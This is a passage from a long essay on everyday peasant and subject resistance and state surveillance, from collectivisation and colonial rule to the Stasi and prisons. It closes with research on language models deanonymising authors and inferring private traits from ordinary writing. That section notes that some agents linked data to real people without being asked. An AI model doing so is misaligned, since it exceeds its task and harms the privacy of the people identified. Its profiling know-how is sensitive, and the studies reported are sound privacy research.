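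Scott attributes the relaxation of those years mainly to peasant resistance. But Stalin had died in March 1953, and in June the Soviet leaders ordered the Hungarian party to change course. The peasants had helped to cause the food crisis that made a change attractive, but they did not decide when it came. The relaxation did not last, and a second campaign at the end of the decade ended most independent farming. Families kept their household plots, which they farmed for themselves alongside their work for the collective.

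### The end of collective farming in China and Vietnam

Chinese peasants under Mao worked in production teams that owed grain to the state. Teams underreported the harvest, exaggerated losses from theft and spoilage, and stored grain in local welfare funds. Members took time from collective work for their own business. By 1978, in Scott's account, the state could not take more grain without risking serious disorder, and many of the reforms that followed simply legalised what peasants and local officials were already doing. Kate Xiao Zhou argues much the same in *How the Farmers Changed China* (1996), describing a movement without leaders or organisation.

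In December 1978 China's party leadership decided to raise grain prices, but it still prohibited contracting farm production to individual households. Some villages in the poor province of Anhui were already doing so in secret. Sympathetic provincial leaders protected them, and Beijing gave way over the next few years. But Jonathan Unger interviewed emigrants from twenty-eight villages for *The Decollectivization of the Chinese Countryside* (1985), and found that in most of them officials above the village had decided how to break up the collective. Peasants seem to have started the change in some places, and the state then imposed it elsewhere.

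By the early 1960s, the Communist Party had brought most farming households in northern Vietnam into cooperatives. Benedict Kerkvliet's *The Power of Everyday Politics* (2005) describes how members responded. They earned points for the tasks they completed, so many worked quickly and carelessly. They saved their effort and manure for their household plots, which were supposed to take up about 5 per cent of the land, and gradually enlarged them. Some cooperatives quietly handed whole fields over to families. The party knew about much of this. It stopped one province's experiment with household contracts in the 1960s and repeatedly campaigned to improve the cooperatives, without much success. In 1981 it allowed household contracts nationwide, and in 1988 it made the household the basic unit of farming.

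Kerkvliet credits the villagers with forcing this change. But food was short and foreign aid was falling, so the party could not ignore them as easily as it had during the war. He also avoids calling everything they did resistance. A villager who skimped on collective work might distrust the cooperative's managers, or suspect that the neighbours were skimping too, without opposing anyone's right to rule. Kerkvliet's broader term, everyday politics, also covers such behaviour.

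### Objections to the idea

Critics who regard these acts as mere coping point out that they are unorganised and self-interested, have no revolutionary aim, and leave the existing order standing. Scott replies that rulers and subordinates are fighting over grain, labour and rent, so a peasant who keeps some grain is taking part in the fight, even if he only wants to eat it. Ordinary participants in revolutions also tend to want something modest, such as a piece of land. And scholars who count only open defiance may be measuring how harsh the repression is instead of how much people object to it. Scott grants that a poacher who hides is in a sense accommodating himself to the law. The dispute matters more for judging people's motives than for judging how much they kept.

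Lila Abu-Lughod suspected that scholars admired resistance too readily. In *The Romance of Resistance* (1990), she describes young Bedouin women in Egypt who defied their elders by buying lingerie and cosmetics, and so became more dependent on husbands with money and on the consumer market. She suggests studying resistance to find out what kinds of power people live under, rather than as proof that they have escaped it. Scott acknowledged failures, such as Soviet collectivisation, but said little about women. In 2017 he told Vinthagen that he had left them out of *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* partly because he had nothing original to add to what feminists were saying.

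Two other critics questioned the line between public performance and private truth. Timothy Mitchell, in *Everyday Metaphors of Power* (1990), objected to the picture of a person whose body obeys while the mind stays free, since power can also shape what people want and what they think possible. Susan Gal, in *Language and the "Arts of Resistance"* (1995), pointed out that talk among friends also has conventions and an audience, so it isn't necessarily more sincere than talk in front of a landlord. Scott had warned in *Domination* against calling public speech false and private speech true, but he never fully answered Mitchell. In a conversation with Vinthagen about the philosopher Michel Foucault, who influenced both Scott and Mitchell, Scott said that if power permeates everything, nobody has anywhere to stand and resist. His reply gives a reason to hope the theory is wrong but no evidence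 against it. Better evidence comes from Sedaka, where poor villagers privately disputed what the rich said about their incomes.

Matthew Gutmann's *Rituals of Resistance* (1993) criticised the concept of everyday resistance for covering so many small acts while drawing attention away from open revolt, which had often accompanied them in Latin America. Scott thought the two were connected, and compared open protest to the tip of an iceberg, with everyday solidarity below the water. He also accepted that powerful people use the same techniques. He told Vinthagen that officials in Massachusetts once tried to reduce welfare spending without changing the law by making the forms longer and opening the offices at inconvenient hours. An observer therefore has to know which side is weaker, as well as what methods it uses, to recognise everyday resistance.

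When Vinthagen asked Scott about employees who work slowly with their employers' knowledge, Scott said that this fell outside his definition because it was not hidden. That answer seems to exclude some of his own best cases, such as desertion from the Confederate army, since officers knew who had deserted. But he also described everyday resistance as resistance that people cannot declare or choose not to. This description fits the deserters better, because they left without announcing that the army had no right to them.

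In *Conflict and Connection* (1994), the historian Frederick Cooper argued that historians of colonial Africa who sort everyone into colonisers and resisters lose sight of the people who dealt with both sides, and of everything else in people's lives. In the 1940s, for example, African workers in French and British colonies went on strike openly and demanded better pay by citing their rulers' own talk of progress and equality. Scott's cases support Cooper's argument more than one might expect. Hungarian and Chinese officials helped to falsify the figures, as the kurakas had done in the Andes, so some of the people who worked for the state also helped others resist it.

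Some of Scott's critics doubted the whole approach. Lahusen's *Everyday Peasant Resistance 'Seen from Below'* quotes one reviewer who called the search for everyday resistance futile. It also reports an objection from Christine White, who wrote about Vietnam, that power structures do more than the peasants' methods to determine whether resistance succeeds. Lahusen defends Scott, but White's point is fair. A worker might go unpunished or be killed for the same foot-dragging, depending on what the ruler knew and was in a position to do about it.

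### What protected people from punishment?

To punish an act, a ruler has to observe it, understand what it is, and attribute it to someone. He also has to have the resources to punish that person and be able to do without whatever work or support he loses by doing so. A failure to meet any of these conditions can protect the people involved. Several of these failures often occurred together, but in most cases one or two provided most of the protection.

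| Case | What the authorities knew | What mainly protected people |
|---|---|---|
| Slaves' night worship | Meetings took place, but seldom where or when | Owners did not observe them |
| Hungarian farmers' hidden animals | Farmers hid livestock, but seldom which farmers | Officials did not observe it |
| Cooked cotton seed in Mozambique | The field was bare | Officials did not understand why |
| Slave spirituals | Who was singing | Masters could not be sure of the meaning |
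| Captain Swing disturbances | What the men wanted | Farmers could not identify them |
| English poaching | Game and wood were disappearing | Neighbours would not testify, and forests were costly to guard |
| Flight from French West Africa | Roughly how many people had left | The French could not reach them across a border |
| Confederate desertion | Which soldiers were missing | Hunting them was costly, and the army needed soldiers |
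| Malaysian tithe evasion | Many farmers paid too little | The ruling party wanted their support |
| Careless work on Chinese and Vietnamese collectives | Output was low | The state needed the food and could not easily compel good work |

In the last four cases, a better-informed ruler might not have collected much more. Poaching was a mixed case. In the eighteenth century, English landowners tried to get around villagers' silence with the Black Act, which made it a capital crime to be in the woods in disguise, so prosecutors no longer had to show that a man had taken a deer. But gamekeepers still had to catch him, in large forests where poachers often outnumbered them. Some keepers gave up after threats, beatings and fires at their cottages.

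Even when the authorities knew about resistance, it helped that nobody mentioned it publicly. A landlord can let tenants fall behind with the rent, but if they declare, in Scott's example, that the land is theirs by right, ignoring them seems to concede the claim. Officials had their own reasons for silence, because reporting widespread evasion meant admitting that a policy was unpopular and that their control of the countryside was weak. Scott told Vinthagen that invisibility was part of the reason such resistance sometimes succeeded, a weaker claim than that it depended on the ruler's ignorance.

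### When is evasion worth the risk?

Economists describe the choice to break a rule with a simple inequality, which Gary Becker developed into a formal theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a person evades if

*G* > *p* × *F*,

where *G* is the gain from evading, *p* is the probability of detection and *F* is the penalty. Take some invented numbers, with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50. If the ruler detects 5 per cent of evaders, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, and evasion pays. If he detects 50 per cent, the expected penalty is 25, and it does not. The balance tips at 20 per cent, where the expected penalty equals the gain.

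This version assumes that the ruler punishes everyone he detects. Let *s* be the probability that he punishes a detected evader. The condition then becomes *G* > *p* × *s* × *F*. *p* is lower when the ruler doesn't see an act, doesn't understand it or doesn't know who did it. *s* is lower when punishment takes a lot of resources or the ruler needs people's work or support, and he may also settle for a smaller *F* for these reasons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he detects every evader but punishes only one in ten. The expected penalty is 1 × 0.1 × 50 = 5, still less than the gain of 10, so people go on evading in full view. Confederate deserters in 1862 were in roughly this position with the death penalty, though they also risked hard labour or branding. Executions were more common later in the war, but sentences still varied so much that they had almost no value as a deterrent,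 according to a historian quoted in Encyclopedia Virginia.

The probability of punishment also depends on how many other people are evading. Suppose evasion is worth 10 to each person, prison is a penalty of 50, and the ruler detects everyone but has room for only 100 prisoners. If 200 people evade, each has a one-in-two chance of prison and an expected penalty of 25, so they would do better to obey. If 1,000 evade, the chance falls to one in ten and the expected penalty to 5. Evasion is worthwhile once more than 500 people take part, but nobody wants to be among the first. Scott describes the same process with motorists. If the speed limit is 55 miles an hour and most traffic moves at 60, the police cannot stop everyone, so they stop the fastest cars, and 60 becomes the real limit. Then a few drivers try 65. Poaching spread similarly when keepers stopped punishing people for taking rabbits.

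The inequality treats a small chance of a terrible loss as equal to a large chance of a mild one, but a family living close to hunger may not. As Lahusen explains, Scott's earlier work on peasants found that they put safety first and preferred a poor but reliable crop to a better one that might fail. Such a family might obey even at a 5 per cent risk if the penalty would ruin it. But a family that will starve if it hands over its grain has little to lose by hiding it, and Scott notes that poachers took more risks after a bad harvest.

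People also accept risks for reasons other than gain. Scott told Vinthagen about Le Chambon, a French Protestant village that sheltered thousands of Jews during the Second World War. When the pastors first asked villagers whether they would hide refugees, most refused, fearing for their own children. Later the pastors' wives brought a Jewish family to the same houses, and many of those who had refused agreed, even though the penalty had not changed.

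### Leverage

Unlike the other protections, leverage does not require the ruler to be ignorant. It may even require him to be informed, because a shortage of grain or soldiers can change his policy only if he realises that the shortage exists and that punishing people will not cure it. The Hungarian and Vietnamese governments both realised this from their own production figures.

People have more leverage when a ruler can't easily replace what they provide. The Malaysian farmers had leverage because of their votes, not their rice. The Confederacy had no other large supply of soldiers. In the Andes, employers competed for workers, so people who fled the Potosí labor draft had somewhere to go.

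The success of everyday resistance also depends on whether force can produce what the ruler wants. Soldiers can empty a granary in an afternoon, but they cannot easily make a farmer weed carefully for a whole season. This is one reason collective farms performed so badly under governments that had little trouble suppressing open protest. In Scott's account of the later Soviet Union, workers on such farms could not bring the system down, but they could choose where to withhold their effort. As a consequence, they had to work a second day on their private plots for very little return.

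Leverage fails when a ruler is willing to accept the damage, as Stalin's government was when it took the Soviet peasants' grain and let millions of them starve.

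## What happened when rulers closed the hiding places?

Few governments have been as ready as Stalin's to accept mass death, but many have tried to eliminate the places and practices that let people evade them. They moved villages behind fences, fingerprinted whole populations and recruited tens of thousands of informers. Rulers willing to spend heavily and tolerate great destruction could often close most of these gaps, but those who also wanted a working economy usually had to leave some open. Corrupt officials, shortages and the need for labour reopened others.

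### From flight to revolt in Burma

Before colonial rule, kings in Java and Burma had little direct control over the countryside. Labour was scarce, so a peasant whose lord demanded too much could often move to another lord's land. Other peasants fled to the forest or attached themselves to a monastery. Adas argues that colonial bureaucracies blocked many of these escape routes, and that peasants who could no longer avoid their rulers became more likely to confront them.

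Britain conquered Burma in three wars between 1824 and 1885. After the last one, officials made people from scattered hamlets live in compact villages, surveyed their fields and put a headman in charge of each village. Headmen had once shielded villagers from the royal court's demands. Now they collected taxes for the British, and in the larger villages a clerk and police helped them. The British soon knew more about Burma's cultivators and their land than the strongest Burmese kings had known.

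The British took decades to close the hiding places in Burma. In 1889 they found that headmen in some districts had reported as little as a quarter of the land under cultivation. Cultivators who couldn't pay their taxes or debts kept moving to unclaimed land in the Irrawaddy delta until it ran short around the turn of the century. In the 1920s many villagers openly refused to pay the capitation tax, a flat charge on every household, and the government seized their grain and stationed police in their villages. Between 1930 and 1932 thousands of peasants joined a series of revolts associated with Saya San, a healer who promised to drive out the British and restore the monarchy.

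This sequence fits Adas's argument, but other things had changed too. The price of rice had collapsed in the Depression, moneylenders had taken over much land, and many rebels wanted to defend Buddhism. Large revolts had also broken out straight after the conquests of 1852 and 1885, when the British hardly knew the terrain and could not have closed many hiding places. Quiet evasion also continued alongside open resistance. After 1900, so many tenants in the delta hid part of their harvest that landlords hired watchmen to guard the fields and granaries. Adas reports in *Market Demand versus Imperial Control* that British revenue officials in India conceded their farm statistics were little better than "absurd guesses" for most of the colonial period.

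### The Women's War

A government that wants to tax people individually usually has to count them first, and they can see the count. In south-eastern Nigeria the British counted the men and then, in 1928, began to tax them. Late in 1929 a district officer told Okugo, the warrant chief of Oloko, an Igbo village, to reassess the people's taxable wealth. As a warrant chief, Okugo was a local man whom the British had appointed to govern for them. He tried to count the women, children and domestic animals, according to an account by Margery Perham, a British writer on colonial administration, in the American Historical Association's *Riot or Rebellion*. A rumour spread that the women would have to pay next.

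Okugo had passed the job to a mission teacher, Mark Emeruwa. On 23 November Emeruwa approached a woman named Nwanyeruwa as she made palm oil, and they came to blows. Accounts differ over exactly what happened, according to History Today's *The Women's War Breaks Out*, but Nwanyeruwa then went to a group of women already meeting nearby to discuss the tax. They marched to Emeruwa's compound and then to Okugo's. More than 10,000 women eventually came to Oloko, according to British Online Archives' *The Women's War in Colonial Nigeria, 1929*. They "sat on" the chief by singing and dancing around his house for days and nights.

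The protests spread across two provinces, and women attacked native courts and European trading stores. Police and soldiers shot dead more than fifty of the women. The government promised not to tax women, though men still had to pay, and over the next few years it replaced the warrant chiefs with councils. Tax was the immediate cause of the protests, but *Tax and Women* (2022) also lists low palm-oil prices, expensive imports, corruption in the native courts and a change in how traders measured the produce they bought.

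The case supports Adas only in part. Igbo women had sent petitions to British officials in 1928, so they did not turn from evasion to open protest all at once. But the revolt shows a weakness in how colonial governments gathered information. Emeruwa had to walk into people's compounds and ask questions, which warned the women about a possible tax before anyone had tried to collect it.

Ricart-Huguet and McAlexander argue in *State disengagement as a response to low-level conflict* that a weak state may respond to resistance by withdrawing from people rather than repressing them or making concessions to them. In Kenya in the 1950s, Britain instead chose to tighten its control, almost regardless of the consequences.

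### Fenced villages in Kenya and Malaya

The Kikuyu of central Kenya lived in homesteads scattered along steep ridges. In 1952 the colonial government declared an emergency to fight Mau Mau, a mainly Kikuyu movement whose members were bound by secret oaths and wanted land and freedom from British rule. Its fighters hid in the forests of Mount Kenya and the Aberdare range, and people in the homesteads sent them food, ammunition and news. The government could not watch so many separate households, so in June 1954 it decided to move them all.

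Caroline Elkins, in *Imperial Reckoning* (2005), gives the official total as 1,050,899 people in 804 villages by the end of 1955. Troops and the Home Guard, a militia of Kikuyu loyal to the government, burned the old homesteads, and the people who had lived there had to build the new huts. Barbed wire and trenches full of sharpened stakes surrounded many of the villages, and guards watched them from towers. In villages that officials wanted to punish, the curfew could last twenty-three hours a day. The authorities also made villagers, most of them women, dig a ditch about fifty miles long to cut off the forest.

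The villages left the fighters hungry, as the government wanted, and by the end of 1956 only a few hundred fighters remained. The villagers went hungry too, because they had so little time to reach their fields. The demographer John Blacker later estimated that the emergency caused about 50,000 more African deaths than normal, roughly half of them among children under ten. He was correcting a much higher figure that Elkins had suggested.

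Some resistance survived even in the detention camps, where the government held well over 100,000 people in all. J. M. Kariuki recalled in his memoir *Mau Mau Detainee* (1963) that prisoners bribed guards, smuggled out letters of complaint and passed news between compounds by word of mouth. At the Manyani camp they called this the *Manyani Times*. In the villages, a new secret society called Kiama Kia Muingi was recruiting by the mid-1950s, and the government banned it in 1958. The government could not fully rely on the Home Guard either. Daniel Branch, in *Defeating Mau Mau, Creating Kenya* (2009), describes people who helped both sides, especially early on, and changed allegiance as the war went on.

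The system was also too expensive and too brutal to last. The emergency cost around £55 million. In March 1959 guards at the Hola camp beat eleven detainees to death, and the scandal in London helped end detention. Kenya became independent in 1963.

Britain had already used fenced villages against communist guerrillas in Malaya. From 1950 it moved roughly half a million people, most of them Chinese farmers without legal title to their land, into about 480 New Villages. Guards searched workers at the gates. In some areas the authorities rationed rice or had it cooked centrally so that it would spoil before it reached the jungle, and shopkeepers had to puncture tins when they sold them. People still smuggled rice out in bicycle frames and under pig swill, but the guerrillas got much less of it.

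After an ambush near the town of Tanjong Malim in 1952, the British high commissioner, Gerald Templer, imposed a twenty-two-hour curfew on the town and cut its rice ration. His men then gave every household a sheet of paper to write down, anonymously, what it knew about the communists. Because people could inform without their neighbours finding out, this broke the kind of silence that had protected English poachers, and arrests followed. Malaya could afford the New Villages more easily than Kenya could, since the Korean War had driven up the price of Malayan rubber and tin. Many villagers received land titles, schools and eventually citizenship, so fences alone do not explain why the guerrillas lost.

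### Soviet collective farms

The Soviet government went further than Britain did in Kenya and took over farming itself. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott describes how little the Bolsheviks knew in the 1920s about the countryside, where some 25 million peasant households farmed strips of land that their villages divided by local custom. Officials did not know how much a household grew, and in the winter of 1927–28 peasants held back their grain because the state was paying too little for it. Stalin first sent squads to seize it. From late 1929 he forced households into collective farms, with the help of 25,000 party members and factory workers from the towns.

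Officials could give a collective farm a single sowing plan and a single delivery quota, and in practice they appointed its chairman. The farm also depended on a state-run station for its tractors, and the station took part of the harvest in return. Scott judges that the farms failed at almost everything the government had promised, such as higher yields, but succeeded in giving the state control over the crop. Collectivization caused enormous losses even apart from the famine. Many peasants killed their animals rather than hand them over, and the number of cattle fell by almost half between 1928 and 1933.

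In January 1933, with people starving, Stalin also ordered the police to stop peasants leaving Ukraine and the Kuban region to look for food. Within about two months, the police had caught some 220,000 and sent most of them home. A new internal passport system kept most collective farmers from moving legally to a city. But factories and building sites needed workers, and their recruiters helped millions of peasants leave the farms during the 1930s.

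To stop farms from hiding grain, the government had inspectors estimate the crop from 1933 while it was still standing in the field. Farm chairmen could no longer lower their quotas by reporting less grain in the barn. But the new figures were far too high, because they did not subtract the grain that rotted, spilled or disappeared during the harvest. The government could use them to take more grain, though it now knew less about how much there was.

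The Soviet state also had to give back some of the autonomy it had abolished. Farm households could not live on what the collective paid them, and in 1935 new rules confirmed their right to a small plot and a few animals. By the late 1930s these plots covered about 4 per cent of the sown land and supplied more than a fifth of farm output. In Scott's view, collective farming survived for sixty years largely because grey markets, barter and improvisation made up for some of the plan's failures.

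### The hills of Southeast Asia

Other people had lived beyond the reach of states for centuries. *The Art of Not Being Governed* (Scott, 2009) describes Zomia, the uplands that stretch from central Vietnam to north-eastern India. Zomia covers 2.5 million square kilometres and is home to about a hundred million people from minority groups. Scott argues that many are descended from people who fled slavery, conscription, taxes and forced labour in the valleys. They moved often, lived far apart and cleared new fields every few years, which made them hard to tax. The hills also slowed armies that could march easily across a plain, an obstacle Scott calls the friction of terrain.

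Colonial rule left this refuge in place and in some ways protected it. According to Scott, European governments administered the hills separately and used their inhabitants as a counterweight to the lowland majorities who resented colonial rule. After independence, lowland governments sent in soldiers, made mobile farmers settle, and built roads and telephone lines. They also moved lowlanders into the hills, a strategy he calls engulfment. Scott says his own theory "makes little sense for the period following the Second World War", because railways, all-weather roads, aircraft, helicopters and information technology had by then reduced the friction of terrain too much.

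Scott regards this as part of a long campaign by modern states of every political kind. In a passage republished by HKW, a Berlin cultural centre, he compares the campaign to the English enclosures and says that only modern states had the resources to carry it out, though they did so "clumsily and with setbacks". Governments wanted the hills' timber and minerals, secure borders, and hill farmers who grew crops that officials could assess and tax.

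The historian Victor Lieberman has questioned how many hill people were refugees from states, since some may have gone uphill for trade, land or better health. If he is right, roads and soldiers ended less deliberate evasion than Scott supposes, but hill people lost just as much autonomy. The date also fits Burma poorly. Ethnic armies there have kept the government out of large parts of the hills since independence, and they took more territory after the military coup of 2021. But these armies have guns and administrations of their own, and many tax the villagers. A family that wants to avoid every government has far fewer places to go than it had in 1900.

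Governments succeeded in closing the hiding places in Kenya, the Soviet Union and much of the uplands, where they were prepared to break up the way people lived and farmed. South Africa and East Germany built ambitious surveillance systems, but they depended on the people they watched to keep mines, factories and offices running.

### South Africa's bureau of proof

Under apartheid, South Africa's white government wanted black workers in the cities but did not want them to settle there. In 1952 it began replacing various older passes with a single reference book, which every African man over sixteen had to carry. It later extended the rule to women, after years of protest. The book contained the holder's photograph and tax record, and a space for the employer's signature each month. Most Africans needed permission to stay in a city for more than seventy-two hours.

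Keith Breckenridge describes the plan behind the pass book in *Verwoerd's Bureau of Proof* (2005). Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister in charge of African affairs, set up a central bureau in Pretoria to hold the fingerprints of every African adult. In principle, officials could use the fingerprints to establish who anyone was and where he was supposed to be, even if he had changed his name or bought someone else's pass book.

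Matching fingerprints by hand takes a great deal of work, because someone has to classify the pattern on each finger and file the set with similar ones before a clerk can use it to identify a stranger. The bureau in Pretoria could not keep up. Unclassified prints accumulated, records went missing or out of date, and the police could not rely on it for a quick answer. A trade in forged and borrowed books developed, and some officials sold the stamps that people needed.

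The pass laws did harm even though the register failed. A policeman could arrest a man for having no book, or a book without the right stamp, without knowing who he was. The sociologist Michael Savage counted more than 17 million arrests and prosecutions under the pass laws between 1916 and 1984. People with the right to be in a city could lose it because of a clerk's mistake.

Even arrests on that scale did not keep people out. Many rural families had no other way to earn a living, so it could be worth risking a few weeks in jail for several months' wages. Employers also wanted cheap labour close by. Deborah Posel's *The Making of Apartheid* (1991) shows how their demands shaped and weakened the controls from the start. The government repealed the pass laws in 1986, after millions of Africans had moved to the cities despite them.

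### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, faced fewer difficulties of this kind. It watched a small country whose language its officers spoke, and almost everyone had a registered address. By 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of some 16 million. Historians usually put the number of unofficial informers between 170,000 and 190,000, though Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk thinks it was nearer 110,000. The highest estimate works out to more than one informer for every ninety people. The Stasi's surviving files would fill more than a hundred kilometres of shelves.

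Informers threatened the hidden transcript because people could no longer be sure that everyone in the room was a friend. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch tried to measure the lasting effect of Stasi informers in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). Simply comparing places with more and fewer informers would be misleading, since the Stasi may have sent more of them to places where people already distrusted one another or the state. The researchers instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which could be very similar but have different numbers of informers because some Stasi district offices recruited more heavily than others.

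They found that after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted other people and institutions less, earned less and were more likely to be unemployed. These results suggest that surveillance damaged the relationships on which quiet resistance depends, and that the damage lasted after the surveillance ended. Because the results concern the years after the Stasi had gone, they do not show how much people hid from it at the time.

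East Germans still found ways around the informers. Someone the Stasi was trying to recruit could tell friends or colleagues, which usually made him useless as an informer, and the officers would drop him. The journalist Günter Gaus called the country a society of niches, because so many people obeyed in public and kept their real interests for family, friends and the garden. The government largely tolerated this, since such people were little threat to it and its officers could hardly have read every report and letter. Software now does part of that work for the police in Xinjiang.

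In a June 1989 report, the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, and identified around 60 people as the hard core. Informers held leading positions in several groups. This information did not help the leadership decide how to respond when 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October. The police and soldiers on hand were heavily outnumbered, the Soviet Union was not going to send troops, and the local authorities let the march go ahead.

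The government had also lost control of its borders. Before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, about three million people had left for the West. The Wall stopped most departures for twenty-eight years, but in September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. The economist Albert Hirschman, in a 1993 essay on the end of East Germany, pointed out that protest grew once people could flee again. Adas's argument would suggest that it should have shrunk. The departures showed those who stayed how weak the government had become, and some marchers chanted that they were staying.

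### Total power in a prison

A prison comes closer to complete control than any country does. Gresham Sykes, an American sociologist, studied the maximum-security prison at Trenton, New Jersey, for *The Society of Captives* (1958). The guards there had all the weapons, and they could count the roughly 1,200 inmates several times a day, search them at will and lock them in their cells. But Sykes found that the guards regularly ignored rule-breaking and that inmates ran much of the prison's daily life.

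The prison depended on inmates to cook, do laundry and work in its shops. Guards could force a man into a cell, but force was a clumsy way of getting him to do these jobs. Prisoners received privileges such as mail and visits on arrival, along with time off their sentences for good behaviour, so they could lose these but had little more to gain. Extra punishments did not always frighten men whose lives were already so restricted, and most inmates felt no duty to obey.

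A guard's superiors judged him by whether his cell block was quiet and clean. He could not achieve that alone, so he overlooked minor offences in return for cooperation on more important matters. Some guards became friendly with the men they spent every day with. Others let trusted inmates take over routine tasks and then found it hard to take those tasks back. A guard also knew that prisoners might one day take him hostage, and that his treatment would depend on how he had treated them. Sykes thought the 1952 riots at Trenton happened partly because officials had tried to recover the power that guards had given up. Tightening the rules removed the inmate leaders who had been keeping order.

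Guards at Trenton could see many of the offences they ignored, so a lack of information was not the main problem. The warden relied on guards to enforce his orders, and the guards in turn relied on prisoners.

Later American prisons removed most of this dependence. At Pelican Bay, which California opened in 1989, men in the isolation unit spent more than twenty-two hours a day alone in windowless cells. They did no work for the prison, and guards pushed their meals through a slot in the door. The unit cost much more to run than an ordinary prison and severely harmed many of the men's minds. Prisoners still talked through the plumbing and sent messages out through lawyers and relatives. In July 2013, four men in the unit led a hunger strike, which about 30,000 prisoners across California joined at its start. Two years later, the state settled a lawsuit over the unit and agreed to end indefinite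 isolation for most of the men there. The men in the unit had no labour to withhold, but courts and people outside the prison cared what happened to them.

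## How much can AI already find out about people?

Governments that tried to watch whole populations, such as South Africa's and East Germany's, usually collected more information than their staff could use. Large language models, AI programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions about new text, can now do much of the work of reading and matching records. They work best on people who have written a lot online, and they cannot analyze a conversation that nobody recorded.

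### Anonymous writing

The English poacher who sent a gamekeeper a threatening letter relied on staying anonymous. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could name the author of a single text without searching the web or choosing from a list. Its largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five models, named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time.

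The same model gave the correct username for 31 per cent of 1,258 recent comments on Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms. It named the author of 69 per cent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2 per cent of comments by people who had not posted there. With short stories, it named every author who had more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads and 4 per cent of those without a Goodreads profile. The models seem to recognise people whose writing was in their training data, so someone who has published nothing is fairly safe from this method.

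Wrong answers were common, but when Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25 per cent or more, it was right 87 per cent of the time. Using another AI to rewrite a text and hide the author's style cut two other models' accuracy on a smaller set of private reviews from about 41 per cent to 15 per cent, but it made little difference for well-known authors.

Imitating someone's writing style can also fool a model into naming the wrong author. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, giving it only their usernames and the forum. For 45 per cent of the 166 users it rated as familiar and had already identified from real comments, the model attributed at least one of the fakes to the person it was imitating. A ruler who relied on such a model could punish someone for a letter that an enemy had forged.

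Models that can search the web also use personal details that people mention in their writing, such as their jobs, home towns and hobbies. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the names and links and asked an AI agent to work out who each person was. It identified 226 (67 per cent) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

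In a second test, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They measured recall, the share of findable people whom the system found, and precision, the share of its answers that were right. When they restricted the system to its most likely matches, so that precision reached 99 per cent, its recall was 45.1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for an older statistical method.

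All these people had chosen to be findable, and Lermen and colleagues accept that people who hide their identities may be harder to identify. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, give some idea of how much harder. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and the best AI systems identified the person behind 47 to 48 per cent of them. But when Wen and Li tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had released without names, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. There may have been others, because they had no list of true names to check against.

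False information still offers some protection. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details in the artificial interviews with plausible false ones, average accuracy fell by half, though several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Andean migrants used the same defence when they gave La Palata's officials false names and birthplaces.

### When the culprit is not in the records

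A ruler looking for the author of an anonymous letter may have no record of that person at all, in which case any name the system gives him is wrong. Lermen and colleagues express the effect on precision as

precision = *π* × *T* / (*π* × *T* + *π* × *M* + (1 − *π*) × *N*).

Here *π* is the share of the people sought who are in the records. Among those people, *T* is the share the system names correctly, and *M* is the share it confuses with somebody else. Among the people sought who are not in the records, *N* is the share for whom it names somebody anyway.

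Suppose, with invented numbers, that *T* is 0.5 and that *M* and *N* are both 0.01. If everyone is in the records, precision is 0.5 / 0.51, or 98 per cent. If only one person in a hundred is in them, precision falls to 0.005 / 0.015, or 33 per cent, so two out of three people the system names are the wrong person. The system can avoid this by answering only when the match is very strong, but then it finds fewer people. In tests on Reddit histories where only one user in 10,000 had a match, it could still find about 9 per cent of the users who had one, at 90 per cent precision.

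### Private facts from ordinary traces

Colonial officials often wanted to know basic facts about people, such as where they came from, how old they were and what they earned. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed study of how well language models could infer such facts from ordinary writing. In one example, GPT-4 inferred that a writer lived in Melbourne from a comment about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make there.

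Staab and colleagues asked nine models to infer eight personal attributes from 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. GPT-4 did best, agreeing with the researchers' own labels 85.5 per cent of the time. It scored 98 per cent on sex, 86 per cent on location and 63 per cent on income. After a commercial tool had removed every place name it could find, GPT-4 still got about 55 per cent of the locations right, partly from regional slang. The researchers estimated that the models did this work 240 times faster than people and for a hundredth of the cost. However, the labels were human judgements based on the same comments, and the researchers had picked forums where people were likely to reveal such things. The study therefore shows that a model can match a careful reader, but not how often either was right about the person.

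Later studies included material other than writing. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested models on artificial profiles containing text and pictures. The best model inferred twelve attributes with 54 per cent accuracy, compared with an average of 36 per cent for people. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that models could infer some facts about people just from the adverts a website had shown them. The models did at least as well as human guessers, but were not always very accurate. From a single browsing session, they got a person's political party right 32 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for human guessers, and both did badly on income.

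Film ratings can identify people too. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a version of the well-known problem of matching anonymous Netflix ratings to individuals. With the fewest clues, the agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities, compared with 56.0 per cent for an older matching method. In some of their other tests, the agents linked data to a particular person without being asked.

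### Coded speech

An observer can identify a speaker without understanding what they mean, as with the slaves' spirituals. People on social media now use substitute words, misspellings and emoji to get past software that removes posts on banned subjects.

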